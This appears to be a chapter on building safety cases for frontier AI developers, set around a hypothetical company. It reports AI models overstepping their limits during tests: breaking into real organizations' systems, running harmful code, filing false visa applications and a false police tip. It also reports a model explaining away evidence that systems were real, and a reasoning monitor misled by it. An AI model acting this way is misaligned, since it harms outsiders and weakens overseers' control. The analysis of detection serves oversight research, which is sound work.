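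Each route should have more than one layer of defense. If an intruder has a 1-in-100 chance of getting past each of two layers, the chance of getting past both is 1 in 10,000, but only if the layers fail independently. An intruder who takes over an administrator account that controls both layers gets past both. After its models entered outside systems during tests, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. The case should therefore state how many layers there are and what they have in common.

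### Weighing the evidence

A penetration test can give strong evidence that an attack route is open, but much weaker evidence that it is closed. The value of a failed attempt depends on who tried, for how long and with what tools. If Calder hires two people for a week and forbids them to approach its suppliers, their failure hardly shows that a criminal group with ten people and several months would also fail.

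An empty alarm log is useful only if a theft would have set off an alarm. Suppose Calder thinks there was a 5% chance that someone would copy its weights last year. If its monitoring would catch 90% of such thefts, a year without an alarm lowers the chance that one happened to about 0.5%. If it would catch only 30%, the chance is still about 3.6%. Calder can estimate the detection rate by staging harmless imitation thefts without warning the security team. This estimate will probably be too high, because a real thief would try harder to avoid notice.

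Someone also has to act on the alarm. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments (the tasks it trains its models on), it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Security staff could make the same mistake, so a staged theft should continue after the alarm goes off, to test whether anyone stops it.

Insider controls are easier to check than motives. Calder cannot know whether all of its 300 researchers are honest, but it can count the accounts that can copy the weights without a second person's approval. The number should be zero, and an auditor can verify this by trying to copy the weights without approval. This check doesn't cover two employees who work together, so the case has to state that limit separately.

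### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, Cathedral, a months-old security startup, reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents exploited third-party business software under an Anthropic program that lets outsiders look for flaws. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

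Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said the intruders never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. The two accounts are compatible if the 12 hours cover only the route that worked.

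Cathedral considers the intrusion a sign that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger the most advanced organizations. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the program's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft and thought the researchers had found a significant problem, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Post. He called the risk from connected outside software common and difficult, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

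The intrusion refutes any claim in a security case that outsiders could not enter Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software, but not a claim that the weights were secure. The days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software slightly support the latter claim, but they came from one team following rules that a criminal would ignore. Whether an intruder with more time could have reached the weights from the business systems depends on how the two connect, which is not public.

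The evidence about monitoring is mixed. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. But the agents had already reached sensitive messages, and the monitoring may have missed other activity. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the company was to notice such use.

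An unnamed government official worried that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, Chinese attackers might soon be able to as well. But Cathedral had raised $160 million, far more than that phrase suggests. A reviewer would need to know what the operation itself cost to rank the attack on RAND's scale.

### The OpenAI arrest

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an engineer on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint alleges that he was near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it, and that a camera OpenAI installed after finding the device recorded him checking the hiding place.

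The former OpenAI engineer pleaded not guilty in November to the single charge against him, intercepting spoken communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) reports that his trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, and that he does not face an espionage charge. On November 24 a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) quotes a defense motion arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors objected that the motion assumed their investigation was over.

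The trial must determine whether he planted the device, but OpenAI could update a security case without waiting for the verdict. Someone put a recorder in a restricted room that had no camera at the time, and staff apparently didn't find it until a few days later. A claim that executives' conversations in that room were private during those days is therefore in doubt. If they discussed security plans there, OpenAI would need to reassess any defense that depended on keeping those plans secret.

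None of this establishes that anyone took a model. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. A reviewer would want to know which records OpenAI searched and whether they would have shown a copy. A verdict on this charge would not show that the room was secure or that the weights had left the building. The case should record these claims as allegations, with a note to update the entry after the trial.

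### Secrecy against outside review

The public has too little information about either incident to judge the company's defenses. Cathedral has not named the software suppliers, which is sensible if other companies use the same products. But a company could also cite security to hide poor defenses.

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 19th-century principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, Calder should be able to publish the general design of its defenses, such as the rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights. The principle doesn't justify publishing flaws that Calder hasn't fixed or the exact behavior that sets off its alarms.

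Calder could publish its claims, the classes of attacker it expects to stop, the date and scope of each test, and a general description of the gaps. For example, disclosing that it has no supported claim about government attackers would warn the public without showing anyone how to break in. Calder would put the details in a confidential version. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar split for audits, with full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Auditors would need confidential access to write the full report.

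Redaction lets a company remove embarrassing findings along with dangerous ones. To guard against this, Calder could let the outside reviewer, who has read both versions, state whether the public one gives a fair impression. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the confidential version. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it prevents Calder from substituting a better document if a regulator asks for the original after an accident. Calder can publish more about a flaw a fixed time after repairing it, unless other companies are still exposed.

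### Patching against retesting

Suppose a supplier warns Calder that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the flagship's misuse filter. Calder can install a patch within an hour, but its full set of safety tests takes two weeks. Waiting for the tests leaves the system exposed to a known flaw, while installing the patch at once means the live system no longer matches the one described in its safety case.

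Calder should usually install the repair and be open about what it no longer knows. It could run a short set of tests within the hour, mark every claim about the filter as provisional, and set a deadline for the full tests. If the short tests show that the filter no longer catches dangerous requests, Calder can restrict the flagship until it fixes the problem. Most repairs are simpler. A change to the office payroll system, for example, shouldn't affect the filter. Calder can decide in advance which kinds of change need no safety test, and occasionally test a few of them to check that they are safe to exempt.

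A company can also switch off vulnerable software. Anthropic disabled the software that Cathedral had exploited and kept it off until the supplier confirmed a repair. A company can do without a sales tool for a few days, but it can't switch off the monitor on its most capable model without stopping the model too.

A freeze can help when changes arrive faster than a company can check them. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating new environments faster than its systems could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them. A freeze like this suits development work, which can wait, but it must exempt urgent security repairs because attackers could exploit unrepaired flaws in the meantime.

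## Policies, decisions and culture as evidence

Calder's outline includes the claims that nobody can switch off a safeguard without a second person's approval and that every new model or setting goes through the same checks before anyone uses it. No test of a model or network could establish either claim, because both are about how Calder's staff behave. The evidence has to come from policies, records and the staff themselves.

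### What a policy proves

Suppose Calder attaches its approval policy to the case as evidence that the safeguards will stay on. The document proves only that the policy exists. Calder also has to argue that the policy is adequate, that staff follow it, and that following it lowers the risk.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exists | A dated document with a named owner | It is a draft that nobody adopted |
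| It is adequate | A list of every way to disable a safeguard, checked against the rule | The rule covers the filters but not the software that routes requests around them |
| Staff follow it | The log of changes, compared with the log of approvals | Engineers use an emergency account at night |
| Following it lowers risk | Faulty requests that a reviewer plants to see whether approvers catch them | Approvers accept every request within seconds |

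Adequacy concerns the rule as written, while the last claim concerns what happens when people apply it. A rule that covers every safeguard and that staff always obey still provides no benefit if the second person approves requests without reading them.

Outsiders can easily check whether a policy exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025, eight of which included conditions for halting development. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so having a policy and obeying it are separate legal duties.

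*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. A company with a lax framework could easily pass a compliance review. Vague wording also makes compliance easier, because a company can hardly break a promise that it "may" do something. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. The August version dropped this commitment and, in many places, said that xAI "may" act where the earlier version had said that it "would".

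Companies do not always follow even clear commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

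Evidence that a policy lowers risk is the hardest to find. Homewood and colleagues give a sample checklist of five yes-or-no items for keeping a safety case accurate after release, such as appointing two people to monitor the case and holding a meeting after each release. A company could answer yes to all five even if its safety case described a model it had since replaced. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem called symbolic compliance, in which people carry out risk management activities as an end in themselves.

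### Reading the records

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's possible sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organization charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as approval emails, document how it carries out its policies. Operational sources, such as staff interviews, show what people do day to day. Technical sources include system logs and the reviewer's own tests. Structural sources are easy to share and carry little security risk, but on their own they provide little evidence of whether anyone follows the policies.

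Decision records are most useful when they include disagreement. A good record of Calder's decision to release the flagship would name anyone who objected, list the test results available that day and state what would have changed the decision. A record written a week later may instead be a justification of the release. Timestamps can reveal a similar weakness in release checklists. If an engineer ticked 40 boxes in three minutes, the completed checklist isn't evidence that anyone did the checks.

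A list of exceptions to a policy is often more informative than the policy itself. Kroll and colleagues cite the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 after the US Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service faster. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, but a reviewer who had read only the navy's maintenance rules would not have known that this work had been cut. An empty list may mean that nobody needed an exception or that nobody recorded one.

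Staffing figures can show that a policy is impossible to follow properly. If three people at Calder must review 60 changes a month, and one person reviews each change, they have about one working day per change. That may be enough for a new greeting but not for a new model. Someone assessing the safety case should also find out who sets the three people's pay and whether those three can delay a release.

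A low number of reported breaches could mean that staff follow the rules or that they are afraid to report violations. To help tell which, Calder can compare the reports with breaches that someone finds independently. Suppose staff reported 10 breaches last year, and a reviewer found 20, including 5 of those 10. Since staff reported 5 of the reviewer's 20, they seem to have reported about a quarter of all breaches. That suggests a total of about 40, although Calder knows of only 25. The true total is probably higher, because staff and reviewers both tend to notice the obvious breaches.

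### Direct support, and trust in other evidence

Evidence about governance can support a claim directly. For example, Calder might claim that its head of safety can stop a release. Her job description would be weak evidence for this, but a record that she delayed a release by nine days in March, against the wishes of the head of product, would be much stronger.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangers and makes recommendations, but the company's framework allows its leaders to decide without the group. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. These rules would support a claim that the board can stop a release, but not that the advisory group can. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leaders' power to override the group.

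Employees may also be free to object but unable to stop a decision. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that the rockets were riskier in cold weather, but managers approved the launch anyway. Kroll and colleagues argue that what matters is whether the organization has agreed in advance to treat such a concern as decisive. For Calder, this could be a rule that an unresolved objection from the testing team automatically delays a release.

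Governance evidence also helps show how far to trust the rest of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to know who produced each document and what incentives the writers had. Those incentives can make a large difference. Suppose Calder thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability, and its testers then report that it does not. Suppose also that testers who are free to report bad news would wrongly clear a dangerous model 10% of the time, while testers under pressure would do so 60% of the time. Both would clear a harmless model 95% of the time. After the report, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 3% if the testers were free to report bad news, but only to about 14% if they were under pressure.

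Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, suffered a run and collapsed. An outsider who saw only the revised model would have needed to know why the assumptions had changed.

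If Calder's head of product sets the testers' bonuses, that is a defeater for every result the team has produced, and Calder should link it to each result in the case. Good governance raises confidence in the results less than bad governance lowers it, because even honest testers will report the wrong answer if their test is poor.

### Can good process replace technical evidence?

High-reliability organizations sometimes achieve strong safety records with equipment they know to be unreliable. According to Kroll and colleagues, they do this by investigating small irregularities, valuing maintenance, and having people with overlapping responsibilities check one another's work. AI developers also work with unreliable technology that they don't fully understand, so one could argue that good organization is their best available substitute for understanding it.

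But these organizations manage weaknesses that they know about. If Calder has no test that would reveal whether the research model can evade its monitors, a careful committee has nothing to act on:

*chance of stopping a dangerous release = chance that tests reveal the danger × chance that someone then acts*

If tests would reveal the danger 30% of the time and managers would act on it 80% of the time, Calder would stop 24% of dangerous releases. Managers who always acted on it would raise this only to 30%, while tests that revealed the danger 60% of the time would raise it to 48% with the same managers.

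Process can make up for missing tests if it limits what the company does. Under a rule of "no test, no release", Calder would hold back every untested model, so it wouldn't need to know which ones are dangerous. The rule would also hold back harmless models, which would create strong pressure to grant exceptions. Because the safety argument would depend on the restriction, Calder would need technical evidence that staff can't use an untested model while it is held back. Even a very good process wouldn't justify claiming that the model is safe to release.

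Technical evidence can't make up for bad process either. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well on a military tanker. The system worked differently on the airliner, but Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues say business pressure led to the suppression of safety work on the system. The tanker's record may have been accurate, but someone free to object could have pointed out that it came from a different aircraft.

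### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for combining technical and operational evidence. Regulators would set a limit for each type of risk, and a developer would have to show that its activities stayed below it. The example limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock from automation.

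The technical evidence comes from a model's outputs, its internal workings and the way its developer trained it. The operational evidence covers information security, safety culture and the ability to respond to emergencies. For example, a developer might need a plan for alerting its leaders and government officials, and a way to withdraw a dangerous model quickly.

Including policies, decisions and culture in the same case improved on arguments that considered only the model. But the proposal includes no method for adjusting a risk estimate in light of operational evidence. If an independent assessor rated Calder's culture highly, a reader couldn't tell whether the estimated risk from biological weapons should fall by half, by a tenth or not at all. The illustrative limits also have no time period, so a developer couldn't tell whether 1 in 100,000 applied to a year or to a model's lifetime.

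Security, emergency planning and culture support a case in different ways. Security evidence can directly support a claim about theft. A good emergency plan limits the damage after another safeguard fails, so Calder could test its plan by running a drill and timing how long it takes to get the model offline. Culture mainly affects how much to trust the other evidence, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

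### Measuring safety culture

The nuclear industry has assessed safety culture for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a strong safety culture as attitudes and behavior that give safety issues the attention they deserve, as an overriding priority. Wasil and colleagues describe how the agency's teams of international experts visit a plant, watch people work, read documents, survey and interview staff, and examine past decisions. The teams assess topics such as training, communication, risk reporting and spending on safety.

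The combination of methods matters because people can distort each one. Homewood and colleagues note that employees might mislead a reviewer because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Written evidence that a company knew of a danger could also be used against it in court. Employees who own shares have another reason to keep quiet if a bad finding would delay a release. In one study Homewood and colleagues cite, groups were more willing to be dishonest when they would share the reward.

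Managers can improve a survey score without improving the culture. They might leave out contractors, run the survey just after a popular decision, or tell staff what the company hopes to hear. Suppose Calder surveys the 300 people who use the research model, 180 reply, and 90% of those say they would feel free to report a safety problem. That is 162 people, or 54% of everyone surveyed. The 120 who didn't reply may just be busy, but they may include the people most afraid to answer.

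An average can also hide the answers that matter most. The five people who run the monitors make up less than 2% of the group, so the average would barely change if all of them felt unable to report a failure. Calder should report results separately for such teams, although anonymity is difficult in a team of five. An outside interviewer could speak to them privately and combine their answers with those of other small teams.

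Questions about events, such as "When did a safety concern last delay your work?", are harder to game than questions about attitudes, such as "Does management value safety?", because a reviewer can compare the answers with release records. Interviews can also reveal problems that no record contains. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

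A company can also appoint an official critic to improve its culture. Experiments on group decisions found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues think the dissent is just procedure. Kroll and colleagues warn that critics without independence, information, protection or influence can create an appearance of scrutiny. A reviewer could ask Calder's critic for examples of decisions that changed because of an objection.

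### Scoring companies

Some organizations assess a company as a whole by scoring it. SaferAI scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. SaferAI weights the criteria by its own judgment of their importance and groups them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process.

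Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, so a low score does not mean a company is worse than its peers. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

SaferAI acknowledges that it scores whether a company's documents contain a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or the company keeps it. NVIDIA got the highest score for risk culture, 75%, for promising to build awareness of risk into daily work and to hold regular safety drills. The score is not evidence that its engineers have taken part in a drill.

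The Future of Life Institute considers a wider range of evidence. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using public information up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts gave letter grades. Each decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every domain. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade.

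Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | SaferAI overall | SaferAI governance | Institute overall | Institute governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

Of the other four companies in the index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

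Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top but differ on the rest. SaferAI scored xAI above Google DeepMind for governance, whereas the institute failed xAI and gave Google DeepMind a C-. SaferAI read only the frameworks, and it gave xAI's framework 75% for protecting whistleblowers. The institute also considered company structure and how each company treated employees who spoke up. Timing may explain some of the difference, as SaferAI scored an Anthropic framework that the company replaced in February 2026, for instance.

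The institute's evidence has gaps too. Companies control most of the information available to it, and it could not assess how much they invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose this. The institute also acknowledges that focusing on what companies document may undervalue safety culture.

### A score or an argument

Scores take much less work to produce than a full safety case. SaferAI's researchers covered twelve companies by reading a little over 100 pages of frameworks, although they wrote more than 100,000 words to explain the results. Using the same criteria for every company also lets readers compare companies and track changes over time. For example, when xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, its scores on outside testing and several other criteria fell.

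The main weakness of an average is that good results in some areas can hide a disastrous one in another. Suppose an assessor gives Calder 90% for testing, 90% for policies, 90% for governance and 10% for security, for an average of 70%, and gives a competitor 65% in all four. Calder ranks higher, even though a thief could easily take its models and run them without the safeguards that earned the high scores. In Calder's safety case, the claim about theft would fail, and the top claim would lose its support however good the other branches were.

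Anthropic's C+ from the institute, for example, averages a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Publishing more documents could raise the overall grade without making a dangerous future model easier to control.

An assessor could instead cap each company's overall grade at its worst domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get D+, Google DeepMind would get D, and the other six companies would fail. The cap would prevent better grades in other domains from hiding a fatal weakness, but it would treat a weakness in any domain as potentially fatal and remove most of the differences between companies' overall grades. To decide which weaknesses are fatal, an assessor needs an argument about how they could lead to harm.

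Arguments are harder to compare than scores on a fixed list of criteria. Calder's top claim is about events that kill at least 1,000 people, while a competitor's might be about events that cause a billion dollars of damage, with a different baseline. Even if both cases were sound, a customer or regulator could not tell from the top claims which company was safer. An author can also make a weak argument persuasive. A fixed list at least prevents a company from choosing its own questions, though companies can game it by adding the sentences that earn points.

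Scores can also serve as evidence within an argument. SaferAI calculated that a framework combining the best commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If Calder says a precaution is not reasonably practicable, a reviewer can look for another company that has committed to it. Calder would then have to explain why it cannot do what a competitor has promised, although records of the competitor doing it would be better evidence than the promise.

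## What incidents show and how they change the case

Incidents provide evidence that nobody planned to collect, unlike tests, interviews and scores. A single incident can contradict a claim that every planned test supported. Like any defeater, it may invalidate one part of a safety case without affecting the rest.

### What kind of failure it was

Suppose an engineer at Calder connects the research model to a real email account for an experiment, skipping the checks that Calder requires for every new setting. The model sends made-up invoices to 200 strangers, and Calder finds out four months later. Its incident record should keep these apart:

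- **Harm:** some of the strangers pay.
- **Near miss:** the invoices all land in spam folders, so nobody pays.
- **Breach of policy:** the engineer skipped the checks, which would count even if the model had sent nothing.
- **Failure to detect:** Calder did not notice for four months.

A company that records only harm would learn nothing from this episode if the invoices went to spam, even though its checks and monitoring failed just as badly either way. The reason a near miss caused no harm also matters. If Calder's own filter had blocked the invoices, the episode would be evidence that one of its safeguards works. But the spam filters belonged to the strangers' email providers, so Calder avoided harm by luck.

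### From the event to the argument

Calder can then work through its safety case in order:

1. **Find the claims that the event contradicts.** The outline claims that the research model cannot act outside a monitored environment, and that every new setting goes through the same checks before anyone uses it. Both are now false as written. The claim about the flagship's filters is unaffected.
2. **Decide whether the fault is local or shared.** A wrong setting on one machine is local. If Calder's software lets any of the 300 people with access connect an outside account unchecked, every experiment has the same fault. Calder should assume that a fault is shared until it has evidence otherwise.
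3. **Search for other instances.** The search should cover everything the fault could have affected, including accounts for payments or file storage as well as email.
4. **Repair the argument or lower the conclusion.** Calder can change the software so that it refuses unapproved connections, and test the change. Until then it has to mark both claims as unsupported.

Lowering the conclusion may mean changing a number. Calder allows a 3-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe from unintended behavior. Suppose it reached that figure by multiplying a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model acts outside its monitored environment during the year by a 3% chance that this leads to a catastrophe. After the fake invoices, Calder can no longer defend the 1-in-1,000 figure. If it now expects one such event a year, it stays within its limit only if no more than 3 in 100,000 such events lead to a catastrophe. That may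 well be true of fake invoices, but Calder would have to argue for it, because its old argument relied on such events being rare.

### Models in real systems, July to October 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own security tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

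All three incidents happened in exercises from the company Irregular in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organization's data. In another, 15 real systems ran harmful code that a model had published. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed anything.

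In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs that its earlier search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to hacking. A scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

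Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The model overstepped its task in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

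In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic calls their impact minimal. In one case, according to a State Department official cited in Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), a test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

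Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip about someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. Its instructions banned logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7.

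### Which claims the incidents weaken

If Anthropic had an organizational case like Calder's, these events would count against several company-level claims:

| Event | Claims it weakens |
|---|---|
| Three incidents found in July | Security tests are isolated from the internet; Anthropic checks that its contractors' test environments are set up correctly; Anthropic would notice if a model reached a real system |
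| Fourth incident, found in August | Anthropic's first search covered every relevant run |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | A model that can reach the internet stays within its task |
| Visa applications | Models in tests don't take actions that affect outsiders |
| False police tip | Instructions rule out harmful actions; Anthropic quickly finds mistakes and tells the people affected |

None of these incidents shows that the model weights were easy to steal. Anthropic ran the July tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

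The evidence against the detection claim is especially strong. In a September letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic has since said that it watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Samples easily miss rare events. For example, a random 5% sample of runs has only about a 26% chance of including any of six bad ones.

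Anthropic appears to have reported some incidents faster than others. It identified the three July incidents on July 24, began notifying the affected organizations on July 27, and published its report on July 30. The police heard about the false tip 81 days after Claude sent it, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A safety case should give separate times for detection and reporting, because better monitoring fixes slow detection, while a deadline fixes slow reporting.

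### Was the fault local?

The July incidents could look like a local fault. The same partner built the exercises that led to all four known break-ins, including the one found in August, and blocking internet access would have prevented them. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a flaw in what the models were disposed to do), because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation.

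By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Researchers went back to points in the Mythos 5 transcript, altered the evidence the model saw and let it continue from there. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also said that it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

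The new explanation affects much more of the safety case. A wrong network setting matters only in the tests that use it, but a model's tendency to explain away evidence of danger is present wherever the model is used. It weakens any argument that the model is trustworthy, including for internal tools that have never been used in a hacking exercise. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, and it found that the filters on a released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These are good reasons to worry less about the public products, but they are less reassuring about internal models that run without the same filters.

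The visa applications are also a reason not to treat the fault as local. Nineteen of the 20 date from August, when Anthropic was already tightening its security tests, so those changes did not cover every way a model in a test could affect outsiders.

### Checking the repair

Anthropic added software that detects when a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, blocks the action and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, specify which targets are off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. It also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false. In October it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works reliably.

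Companies also need evidence that their repairs work. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report. This test is necessary but easy to pass, because engineers can design a blocker around the cases they already know. Another of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

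Anthropic also simulated the incidents and tested newer models in the simulations. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far this result applies outside a simulation. At face value, it supports a claim that the newer models behave better, but not that they can safely run outside a sealed environment.

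### What a clean record proves

If a system completes *n* independent runs without an incident, the 95% upper limit on its chance of an incident per run is about 3/*n*, the same as for passed safety tests. If each run has the same chance *p* of an incident, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 runs without an incident, the limit is 0.03%.

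That assumes Calder would have noticed every failure. If its search would find only a share *d* of them, then:

*upper limit on the failure rate = 3 ÷ (d × n)*

| Share of failures the search would find | Upper limit after 10,000 runs with none found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |

If nobody searches, a clean record puts no limit on the rate at all.

The runs also have to be independent, which they often aren't. Four of the six runs that Anthropic found in July came from one exercise and attacked the same organization. When an environment has a wrong setting, every run in it has the same problem, so the number of environments matters more than the number of runs. If Calder ran 10,000 tests in 20 environments and confirmed that all 20 were sealed, up to about 14% of its other environments could still be open.

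An incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. After the wider search, Anthropic knew of seven bad runs among 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell about 3,000-fold in six weeks, probably because most of the added transcripts came from settings where the model couldn't reach a real system and so couldn't break into one. In the UK institute's tests, where the internet was open, the model overstepped in 21% of runs, although that figure counts a broader kind of event. An organizational case should therefore use the rate from the conditions closest to those its claim covers.

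Anthropic's wider search also provides some evidence about *d*, because it found all four incidents that the company already knew about. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would catch four out of four 5% of the time, so the result can't rule out a search that misses about half of them. But even a search that poor would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one of five further incidents. Many more are therefore unlikely to be hidden in those transcripts, as long as any that remain resemble the known ones. Anthropic designed the search after studying those four, so a different sort of incident might be harder to find. Planting imitation incidents, like the staged thefts, would give Calder a better estimate of *d*.

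### Why looking hard can make a company look bad

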